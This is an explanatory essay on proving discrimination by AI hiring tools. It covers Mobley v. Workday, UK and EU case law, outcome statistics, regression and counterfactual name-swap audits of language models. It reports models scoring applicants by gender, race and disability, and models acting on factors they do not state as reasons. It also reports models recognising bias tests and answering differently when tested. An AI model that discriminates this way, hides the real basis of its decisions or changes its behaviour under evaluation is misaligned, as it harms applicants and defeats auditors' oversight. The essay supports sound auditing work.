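Knowledge may provide the connection. At a hearing in the Workday case, Judge Lin asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers using it don't. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. Judge Lin used the example to explain why vendors should be liable as agents, since otherwise nobody would be. In the toy screener's case, nobody has the knowledge that the vendor has in her example. But an employer that receives an analyst's report on *u* and keeps using the screener has decided to keep a rule that it knows deducts points by race. That looks much more like intent than a general awareness of unequal results does.

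### Direct discrimination in the UK and the EU

The nearest equivalent of disparate treatment in British and EU law is direct discrimination, for which the employer's motive matters less. The UK's Equality Act 2010 defines it as treating someone less favorably "because of" a protected characteristic. The leading case, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), was about a swimming pool that let in people of state pension age for free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr. James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. Although the council meant to help pensioners, the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because Mr. James would have swum for free if he had been a woman.

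UK judges examine a decision-maker's mental processes only if the criterion used is not discriminatory in itself. When they do, the claimant need only show, under *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), that the protected characteristic significantly influenced the decision, even unconsciously. A screener that takes group membership as an input would probably be found discriminatory without this inquiry, and one that uses a perfect proxy might be too. For a model that combines race with legitimate information, a tribunal would have to decide whose mental processes to examine. It could examine those of a developer or manager, or treat the model's computation as equivalent to an unconscious influence.

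The 30 applicants with *q* = 5 could argue that the deduction significantly influenced their scores, though a UK tribunal can reduce compensation to reflect the chance that a claimant would have been rejected anyway. The burden of proof also favors claimants more than it does in the United States. Once a claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer must prove there was none, whereas a US employer only has to produce evidence of a nondiscriminatory reason.

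EU law has similar rules. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination can't depend on proof of fault. But the reason for a decision can still matter, as in *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company had mounted its electricity meters on poles, six or seven meters up, in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, though it normally put them within reach. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had.

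The UK also has a counterpart to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination, and one case on it is directly relevant to opaque models. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and minority ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test at much lower rates than their colleagues, and nobody could say why. The UK Supreme Court held that claimants need only prove that a practice puts their group at a disadvantage and that they suffered that disadvantage themselves, without explaining why the practice has that effect.

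### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's case against Workday rests on disparate impact. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants by race, sex, age and disability. They have to prove that a specific practice caused a significant disparity, but not that any model contained an estimate of a protected trait. Judge Lin allowed them to ask to restore their claims of intentional discrimination if Workday's documents or testimony show such intent.

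Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That would help against a claim of intentional discrimination, but it doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact. It also doesn't establish whether the tools use or identify those characteristics, because a network can learn to estimate a trait nobody trained it to identify.

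The age claim has advanced furthest as a group action. Judge Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join. At that stage he needed little more than plausible allegations that their situations were similar. She held that applicants can seek a court order against the practice without showing that they were qualified or would have got the job, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. The toy applicants with *q* = 5 could therefore join a case like this one, although she noted that qualifications could affect a claim for damages.

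That July she declined, for now, to exclude people screened by HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025). In March 2026 she rejected the argument that the ADEA lets employees but not job applicants sue for disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have accepted that argument, HR Dive notes, so Workday may well raise it again on appeal. She refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately, according to a July 2026 entry in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

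Her March ruling also shows that a disparate impact claim may need some account of the mechanism. She dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma because the complaint contained no facts about how Workday's products disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubts that a screening tool could detect cancer or asthma from a job application. The plaintiffs then alleged that the tools pick up signs such as medical leave and gaps in employment. In June 2026 Judge Lin let the amended claim proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She decided only that the new allegations were within the changes she had permitted, not whether they were true. She also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because the plaintiffs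 allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the wider class action and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. If she agrees, its members would have to sue one by one, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). She will examine the evidence more closely at the March 2027 hearing than she did in 2025. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. Bot Mutiny also reports that, according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data contained no ages.

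Workday also argues that if its tools caused the rejections, one might expect results to differ between employers that used a disputed feature and those that didn't. The people who joined the lawsuit describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched the feature on and nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications fail at any employer, and these accounts come only from people who joined a lawsuit about being rejected, so the comparison can't reveal a moderate effect. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

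Evidence from inside the models could still help at several points. Workday says that each customer configures the features for itself, which raises the question of how far employers' preferences, rather than Workday's own algorithms, drive any disparity. In 2025 Judge Lin treated this as a question that evidence common to the whole group could answer, and examining the models could help to answer it. Examining them could also reveal a less discriminatory alternative. In the toy screener, setting *u* to 0 would raise group B's interviews from 40 to 70, the same as group A's, without changing the ranking of applicants within either group, so an employer would find it hard to explain why it needed *u*.

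### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has largely turned against the theory Mobley relies on. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the guidance on AI hiring tools the agency cited in supporting him has since been deleted.

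The agency has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July 2026 its commissioners also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. The agency argues that it doesn't need the data to enforce the law and that collecting it is a substantial burden. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) notes that losing the data could hamper efforts to protect workers from discrimination. The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't show whom a screener rejected, but they can show that an employer's workforce looks unusual.

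Title VII still provides for disparate impact claims, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still bring these claims, though without the EEOC's investigators or its support in court. Some states, meanwhile, have tightened their rules. Mills reports that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited uses of AI in employment decisions that have a discriminatory effect. In Connecticut, since October 2026, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing out that it used an automated tool, but a claimant who alleges intentional discrimination still has to prove the intent.

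## What outcome statistics show

A disparate impact claim starts with a comparison of outcomes, and many claims of intentional discrimination do too. The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get what they applied for. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives a selection-rate ratio. For the toy screener, it is

$$\frac{40/100}{70/100} = \frac{40}{70} \approx 0.57$$

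### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

US enforcement agencies have had a threshold for this ratio since August 1978, when they adopted the guidelines explained in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*. Under the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B would need 56 interviews to meet this threshold, but it gets 40. Law360 reported that the EEOC wants to rescind decades-old guidelines, which are probably these.

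The rule is rough. If an employer accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92 and the employer passes, although it rejects the second group five times as often. The result also depends on whom the analyst counts. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a district's teaching staff should be compared with the qualified teachers in the local labor market, and that the employer could respond with figures on its actual applicants.

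A gap can also arise by chance, especially when the groups are small. A significance test calculates how often a gap at least as wide would appear if group membership had nothing to do with selection. If the toy screener's 110 interviews were assigned at random among its 200 applicants, a gap of 30 or more interviews would appear less than once in 10,000 tries. With only ten applicants in each group, and 7 and 4 interviews, the ratio is still 0.57, but random assignment would produce a gap of three or more interviews about 37% of the time.

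Large numbers cause the opposite problem. If each group has 100,000 applicants and the selection rates are 50% and 49%, the ratio of the rates is 0.98, but the gap is more than four times the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Courts often become suspicious at two or three times that size. A vendor that handles millions of applications could therefore have a highly significant disparity that barely affects anyone's chances, which is a reason to report the size of a gap along with its significance.

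### The same ratio from a screener that ignores the group

Ruling out luck leaves every other explanation open. A screener that scores on *q* alone could produce the same totals. Suppose a second screener does this with the same cutoff and the same group A, but its group B has 20 applicants with *q* = 9, 20 with *q* = 7 and 60 with *q* = 5.

| | Interviews at *q* = 9 | Interviews at *q* = 7 | Interviews at *q* = 5 | Total |
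|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, either screener | 40 of 40 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 70 |
| Group B, first screener | 40 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 40 |
| Group B, second screener | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 60 | 40 |

Both screeners have a ratio of 0.57 and the same significance test result, so nobody could tell from the totals which one relied on group membership, no matter how many applicants there were.

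The rows do differ at *q* = 7, where the first screener interviews everyone in group A and no one in group B. An analyst who knows each applicant's qualification can therefore tell the two cases apart by comparing applicants with equal qualifications.

### Regression with controls

Regression extends this comparison to many characteristics at once. The analyst fits a formula to past decisions, such as

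$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g + \beta_2 q + \text{error}$$

where β₁ is the estimated difference in score between members of the two groups who have the same qualification. The qualification is a control, a characteristic that the comparison holds constant. For the first screener, β₁ comes out at −2, which is exactly the deduction. For the second it is zero.

That works because *q* is the only other thing either screener uses. In the second screener's case, group A averages 7.2 on *q* and group B averages 6.2. If the analyst has no record of *q*, a regression on group alone gives β₁ = −1, and the screener appears to deduct a point for membership in group B. This is omitted-variable bias, which in this simple case equals the omitted variable's effect on the score multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages, here 1 × −1. In the first screener's case, the groups have the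 same average *q*, so leaving it out doesn't bias β₁.

Leaving a relevant factor out of a regression can make discrimination look larger or smaller than it is. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), written for judges, describes a hypothetical pay case in which the expert can't measure skill but knows that the women are more skilled than the men on average. A pay gap estimated without accounting for skill would then understate the discrimination.

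Omitted variables are a particular problem with language models. If a screener takes ten numbers as input, an analyst with the records can control for all ten. A language model takes the whole résumé as input, so the wording of a job description might affect the score, and no regression can include every feature of a text.

### Controls that contain the discrimination

Adding controls can also hide reliance. Suppose the developer splits the toy screener into two steps. The first computes a "suitability rating" of *q* − 2*g*, and the second selects everyone rated 6 or higher for an interview. Applicants with the same rating always get the same result, so an analyst who controls for the rating finds no difference between the groups, even though the rating already includes the whole deduction.

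Courts have faced this problem with job grades and performance ratings. The National Academies cite *Moussouris v. Microsoft* (2018), in which the judge approved leaving out two variables that gender bias might have tainted. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York* (1988), by contrast, the court accepted academic rank as a control in a pay case because the university had shown that it didn't discriminate in assigning ranks. Anyone using such a control needs separate evidence about how people got their grades, ratings or ranks.

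Proxies raise the same difficulty. When the toy developer replaces *g* with a postcode that matches it exactly, a regression that includes both cannot divide the two points between them. If the match is looser, the regression can divide them, but an analyst who finds a small β₁ reassuring has assumed that the postcode is a legitimate reason for a lower score.

### Equal rates that hide reliance

Equal selection rates don't show that a system ignored the group. The earlier screener that penalized group B for one job and favored it for another had equal totals. A difference in qualifications can also make the rates equal. If the original toy screener had a stronger group B, with 70 applicants at *q* = 9, 20 at *q* = 7 and 10 at *q* = 5, it would interview 70 of them, the same number as in group A, and the ratio would be 1. Without the deduction, it would interview 90.

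In *Furnco Construction Corporation v. Waters* (1978), an employer accused of racial discrimination offered statistics showing that its workforce was racially balanced. The Supreme Court held that the statistics were relevant to the employer's motive but could not conclusively prove that it had not discriminated.

### Separating permitted routes from forbidden ones

Path-specific analysis tries to divide the total effect of a characteristic among the routes by which it affects the score. In the first toy comparison, group membership lowers the average score by 2 points, all directly. In the second, it lowers the average by 1 point, entirely through qualifications, assuming that group membership caused the lower qualifications.

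Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, applied the idea to models that score résumés. To get applicants whose characteristics go together as they do in real life, they built 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations, including nurses, software developers and construction laborers. They took each applicant's gender, race, age, state and education from a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey, predicted years of experience using a long-running household study, and drew first names from Social Security records and surnames from census data. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé, which a model scored from 0 to 100 for suitability.

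They then split the effect of gender or race into three parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{direct} + \text{through qualifications} + \text{through proxies}$$

Education and experience count as qualifications, and name and state count as proxies. For gender, the direct part is the average change in score if women became men while their education, experience, name and state stayed the same. No one can observe that change, so the researchers estimate it by fitting statistical models to the scores. Qualifications and proxies may affect each other, so the size of each part can depend on which of the two changes first. The researchers therefore average the results from both orders.

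A total effect near zero can hide larger effects that cancel out. When GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored software developers, the total effect of being male was −0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. This total was the sum of a direct effect of −0.88 and a proxy effect of −0.78, both favoring women, and a qualifications effect of +1.63, favoring men. An auditor looking only at average scores would have missed all three. The effects are small on a 100-point scale and would matter mostly to candidates close to a cutoff.

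Yu and colleagues ran 120 such evaluations, varying the model, occupation, résumé format and protected characteristic. They counted an effect as present when its 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) excluded zero. The patterns below can overlap.

| Pattern | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé doesn't state gender or race | 49 of 80 |
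| Direct and indirect effects that cancel, leaving no detectable total | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

The first row is the most striking, since chance alone would produce about 4 such results in 80. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models infer gender or race from the rest of the résumé and use the inference, but coarse controls could also explain the result. If a résumé doesn't state gender, gender can affect the score only through the text, so a "direct" effect must come from something in the text that the controls missed. The analysis sorts first names into typically male, typically female and neutral (and by typical age), states into four regions, and education into three levels, one of which includes both associate's and bachelor's degrees. If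 men and women hold these two degrees at different rates, and the model prefers one, some of that legitimate preference could appear as a direct effect of gender.

Photographs provide a partial check on the measure of direct effects. For models that read images, the researchers attached a synthetic portrait to some résumés, which made gender visible. The direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons. For construction laborers scored by InternVL2-8B, it rose from 0.14 points in favor of men to 7.36. A measure of direct effects should rise when gender becomes visible, although the portraits may also have differed in hairstyle or glasses.

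The method depends on several assumptions. In the résumés, first names depend only on gender and age, and surnames only on race, whereas real names also vary with region and class. The causal estimates also require that no unmeasured common cause connect the protected characteristic with the score or with the qualifications and proxies. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on a model with a known bias, which would show whether it gives the right answer.

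The division into qualifications and proxies is also a choice, as they acknowledge. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court condemned a diploma requirement. An analysis that treats education as a business necessity assumes what the employer in that case failed to prove. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object even earlier, to treating schooling as separate from race or sex and only a carrier of their effects.

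### Why courts rely on statistics anyway

Despite these weaknesses, courts have accepted statistics as circumstantial proof of intentional discrimination for decades. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a Supreme Court case, the government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of long-distance driving jobs. These workers made up 9% of the company's 6,472 employees but held only 13 of its 1,828 long-distance driving jobs. The company replied that turnover had been low since Title VII took effect, so the figures reflected older hiring. But it had hired many drivers in that period, almost all of them white. The government also presented more than 40 specific instances of discrimination. The Court upheld the finding against the company, adding that statistics "are not irrefutable" and that their usefulness depends on the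 surrounding facts.

Many courts have since looked for individual instances of discrimination as well as statistics. *Class Claims*, a legal analysis of group discrimination suits, says these courts usually add that strong enough statistics can be sufficient alone.

In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court held that leaving out a variable normally makes a regression less persuasive but not inadmissible. North Carolina's agricultural extension service had run a separate, lower-paid branch for Black staff until 1965. Regressions that controlled for education, tenure and job title found that Black employees still earned $331 a year less than comparable white employees in 1974, and $395 less in 1975. An appeals court rejected this evidence because it left out other influences on pay, such as differences between counties. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that a claimant doesn't have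 to prove discrimination with scientific certainty. Some regressions may still be too incomplete to admit, according to a footnote quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US Supreme Court Again Strikes Down a Regression Model*.

The claimants in *Bazemore* also showed how to answer an objection about an omitted variable. The government presented evidence that Black employees were not concentrated in the counties that contributed least to pay. If so, county differences could hardly explain the pay gap. The employer's own expert found a gap of $384 for 1975, which widened to $475 when the expert controlled for employees' performance rankings.

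Some courts put the burden on the party that objects to a regression for omitting factors. The National Academies cite *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), which required an employer to show that the missing factors would have weakened the disparity. But in a case against Sears the same year, another appeals court upheld a finding that the EEOC's regressions had no persuasive value, because they didn't reflect how the company made its hiring decisions.

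Someone like Mobley can also compute outcome statistics without access to the model. These statistics describe what happened to real applicants under the settings each employer used, which a later test of the software might not reproduce. But they require a record of who belongs to which group, which can be hard to get, as Workday's point about the missing ages shows. According to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026), the EEOC proposes to end the workforce reports that companies with at least 100 employees have submitted since 1966. The agency has used these reports to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations.

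The toy screeners' identical ratios matter much less in a disparate impact claim, because the disparity is itself an element. Applicants in the second group B could challenge the scoring on *q*, and the employer would have to justify it.

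## What changing the input shows

Anyone who can run the two toy screeners with identical interview rates can easily tell them apart by changing only an applicant's group signal. The score changes in the first screener and stays the same in the second. This counterfactual input test avoids the main weakness of outcome statistics, because the two versions of the application can't differ in a qualification that nobody recorded.

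### From employers to language models

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment on human employers, résumés with White names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer, according to Gao and colleagues.

Experiments like these show how names affect callbacks on average. They do not show whether another name would have changed a particular rejection, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. A language model normally keeps no memory of earlier runs, so a tester can submit the same application as often as they like, changing one detail, and compare the decisions.

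### Sixty changed decisions

Switching *g* for all 200 applicants in the first toy screener produces 200 pairs, each with a group A and a group B version of the same person.

| Decision as group A | Decision as group B | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Interview | 80 |
| Interview | No interview | 60 |
| No interview | Interview | 0 |
| No interview | No interview | 60 |

The decision changes for the 60 applicants with *q* = 7, and every time it is the group A version that gets the interview.

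McNemar's test, the usual one for such pairs, looks only at the pairs where the decision changed. If the factor had no systematic effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, like heads and tails. With *b* changes in favor of one group and *c* in favor of the other, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. The toy screener's value is 59²/60, or about 58. The test is hardly necessary here because the screener is deterministic, so a single changed decision proves that the group signal mattered to that applicant.

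The gap in yes rates can understate how often names change a model's decisions. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs, only the White-coded name got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-coded name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs accounts for the 2.12-point gap and gives a McNemar's test statistic of about 186. But the names changed the decision in 1,396 pairs, nearly three times that difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, they changed it in 3,643 pairs. Given its 3.01-point gap in favor of Black-coded names, roughly 2,180 of these changes favored those names and 1,460 went against them. If the two numbers had been equal, McNemar's test would have detected no effect, even though the names changed thousands of decisions.

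Race may not explain all of these changes. Two White-coded names also differ from each other, and replacing one with the other could change the outcome in a borderline case. Swapping names within one group would show how many changes to expect from a different name alone.

### When the answers are random

When a model samples its answers, some pairs will differ only by chance. Over many pairs, these differences favor both sides equally, so they don't create a gap, but they make any single changed pair weak evidence.

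Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that some may remain, because two of the services they used added sampling they couldn't control. A test at temperature zero may also differ from the way an employer runs the model. The alternative is to repeat each request and compare the rates. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) ran every combination of name and prompt 100 times.

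### An automated search for unstated factors

Most input tests start from somebody's suspicion about a particular factor. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that step in the study that produced the loan example. Their procedure has four parts:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might sway a biased evaluator. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
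2. For each factor, a second model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that removes or reverses it. A third model checks whether the edits changed anything else. This check eliminated 42% of the factors.
3. The procedure drops any factor that the tested model gives as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses, or in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.
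4. McNemar's test runs in stages, starting with about 200 applications and doubling, and stops early if the evidence is already overwhelming or a clear result has become very unlikely.

Testing many factors produces false positives. If a hundred factors have no effect, about five will still pass a 5% significance test. Arcuschin and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of factors tested, and got thresholds between 0.03% and 0.16%. Thresholds this strict make small effects easy to miss. If the decision changes in a fifth of 1,600 pairs, an effect has to reach about 4.6 percentage points to have an 80% chance of detection at a 0.1% threshold.

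They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table gives the range of effects, in percentage points, across the models that showed an effect.

| Task | Applications | Factors tested | Unstated factors that raised acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a software engineer | 1,336 | 90 | Female (2.8–5.1), Black (2.7–5.1), Spanish speaker (4.0) |
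| Approving a loan | 2,500 | 152 | Female (1.5–2.8), ethnic minority (2.0–6.0), minority religion (3.7), good English (2.1–4.8), formal tone (3.3–4.4) |
| University admission | 1,500 | 79 | Female (2.6–6.0), racial minority (2.6–5.8) |

The 52 effects averaged 3.4 points. All the gender effects favored women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favored minorities. About a third of the 95% confidence intervals include zero, but the method used to calculate them treats the two versions as separate samples and so loses the precision gained by pairing them.

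A set of changes as lopsided as the religion result would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. Any single pair is much weaker evidence, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and answered each version only once. Given the same application again, the model might have made a different decision. The same caution applies to the study's most striking pair, in which a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged possible fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the income strong when it described him as African American.

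To measure how often the procedure errs, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to follow a secret rule, such as always approving men, in each of 40 setups. The procedure detected the rule in 34 of them and identified its direction correctly each time. In the other six, it misclassified the factor as one the model had given as a reason. An absolute rule is much easier to detect than a 3-point tendency, so the detection rate for realistic biases is probably lower. When the researchers ran the loan test five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found a gender effect in all five runs but an ethnicity effect in only two. Failing to detect a factor in one run is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't affect the model's decisions.

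### Comparing race with work experience

A gap in percentage points doesn't show how much a forbidden factor matters compared with legitimate ones. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) measured both kinds of factor on the same scale, using 29 models and 177 occupations. The researchers generated 100 candidates per occupation with known education, grades, experience and skills. Each candidate's résumé came in eight versions, one for each combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two different candidates.

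The researchers fitted a formula to these choices:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)} = \beta \cdot \Delta\text{demographics} + \delta \cdot \Delta\text{qualifications} + \lambda \cdot \Delta\text{position}$$

Each Δ is the difference between candidates *i* and *j*, and position is the order in which the model read them. The formula resembles the regressions that experts run on real hiring records, but here the researchers wrote the résumés and gave every candidate all eight identities, so demographics can't be a proxy for a qualification that the formula leaves out.

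The next table shows the weights for the 20 models that went through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. The last column converts each weight into the chance of beating an otherwise identical candidate.

| Difference between the candidates | Weight | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Female rather than male | +0.119 | 53% |
| Black rather than White | +0.079 | 52% |
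| Disabled rather than not | −0.066 | 48% |
| One more year of education | +0.122 | 53% |
| One more year of work experience | +0.522 | 63% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that being female helped a candidate about as much as a year of education, but it helped less than three months of work experience. The weights also varied with the rest of the résumé. For example, the models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same skills, so the average effect depends partly on which résumés the tester uses.

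The title's claim about alignment, another name for this post-training, needs qualifying. In ten comparisons of a model before and after post-training, the advantage for women grew by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%. But the weights on qualifications also grew, by 235% to 352%, because the models had previously chosen almost at random. Relative to the weight on experience, the advantage for women rose only from the equivalent of 3.3 months of experience to 3.8, and the disability penalty fell from 4.4 months to 2.6.

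### What a name signals

Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race, which few real résumés do. Most testers signal race through names, which can also suggest education, income and citizenship, as Crabtree, Kim and colleagues note in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (2023). A model that gives a lower score to a candidate named Jamal may be responding to perceived class. Salinas and colleagues accept that their test measures the effect of a name, not of race. They conclude that such tests are evidence of disparate impact rather than disparate treatment, though they acknowledge that some legal scholars disagree. A court could treat a strong response to Black-coded names as circumstantial evidence of disparate treatment.

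The result may depend on how the tester signals race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice. They signaled the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or African American Vernacular English. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced racial gaps in opposite directions. A test using only one signal would have found a different direction from the majority of signals 32% of the time, although this rarely happened with names.

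An edit can also change more than the tester intends. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in how they described the candidate, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. The researchers then tested the two kinds of change separately on 300 résumés, using four models in two recruiter roles. The "male" descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. For GPT-4o-mini, the name, title and pronouns had no significant effect in either role. Someone who saw only the first comparison would have attributed that model's gap to the candidate's gender, though it may have come entirely from the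 descriptions.

Testers can address much of this by splitting up their edits in the same way, choosing names whose associations researchers have already surveyed, and trying several signals. After finding that QwQ-32B favored Spanish speakers, Arcuschin and colleagues used a similar approach to test whether it was rewarding a language skill or an ethnic association. They added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tried them on four models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German never raised it by more than 2. That points toward ethnicity, but the samples were small, Mandarin had a large effect on one model, and QwQ-32B wasn't among the four models tested.

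### Unrealistic applications and sensitive prompts

Automated edits can produce unlikely applicants, such as the one in the religion example with the Hispanic-coded name Miguel Garcia and a Hindu affiliation. A set of identical applications under different names is even less likely, and a model may recognize it as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave such sets to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and the models ranked all the candidates equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described a fairness or bias test in 89% of their answers. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby or neighborhood differed, so they may have done so because the applications were otherwise identical rather than out of caution about race.

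Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by spreading the names over applications of different quality, so that each race appeared equally often at every level. The share of answers describing a fairness test fell to 2%. Their 36 planned comparisons covered ratings, yes-or-no decisions and disguised rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none showed a significant effect of race or gender. The researchers also tested their method by planting artificial biases in the results. It reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so names could still have small effects.

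The wording of the prompt can also change the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested models as judges of other models' answers, reports that an equivalent prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some instability of this kind is random. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured instability of 10.5% across three wordings of a question and 6.3% across three identical requests. Context can also change the size of a bias. Salinas and colleagues found that adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as a candidate's previous salary, removed the differences between names in most scenarios. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details about the employer led to biases that had not appeared with simpler prompts.

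The remedy is to test the system the employer uses, with that employer's prompt, settings and applicants. The result may not carry over to other employers. This would be a limitation in a case like Mobley's, where Workday says each customer configures the software for itself.

### Factors that nobody tests

An input test can find only the factors that somebody thinks to change. Arcuschin and colleagues' procedure widens the search by using a model to generate candidate factors. It found that formal writing was a factor in loan decisions, but it still misses any factor the model doesn't generate. People can add their own candidates. If outcome statistics still show a gap after testers have ruled out the obvious signals, that is a reason to keep looking. Testers should also change signals in combination, in case two of them hide each other's effect.

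### From the average to one applicant

Keita and colleagues note that results for a single résumé can go in either direction, even where the average clearly favors men. For this reason, *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of nearly a million résumé summaries written by language models, adds case-by-case comparisons to its group averages.

To learn why a particular person was rejected, a tester can rerun that person's application with the forbidden factor changed. This is close to a direct test for a but-for cause. In the toy example, it separates the rejected applicants with *q* = 7 from those with *q* = 5.

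When a model samples its output, changing the input shows how the probability of an outcome changes. Suppose an applicant's résumé leads to an interview in 30% of runs as submitted and in 36% with a different name. The original name has raised the chance of rejection from 64% to 70%. If the new name never turns an interview into a rejection, then 6 of every 70 rejections, or about 9%, would have been interviews without the original name. The applicant could prove that the name affects the odds and still fall far short of showing that it more likely than not caused the rejection. That would require the name to more than double the chance of rejection. A motivating-factor claim might be easier to establish, because it doesn't require a different outcome.

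Rerunning an application also requires the same version of the model, which could easily be retired before a lawsuit ends. Keita and colleagues had to leave GPT-3.5 out of their second experiment because it had been retired.

### Where no clean edit exists

A well-run test uses an edit that changes only the suspected signal, enough pairs or repetitions to rule out chance, and the configuration in use. If the decisions then differ systematically, the model relied on that signal. The tester can prove this without knowing how the model works internally. But the test doesn't show how the signal had its effect. In the toy screener, the same 60 decisions would change whether all or none of the two-point deduction went through *u*.

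Some signals can't be changed without changing other things too. Replacing Morehouse on Derek Mobley's résumé with another college would change more than what the résumé suggests about race. A model might also infer a woman's gender from many small clues in her career history and writing style. Removing one clue would leave the others, and removing them all would effectively turn the application into another person's.

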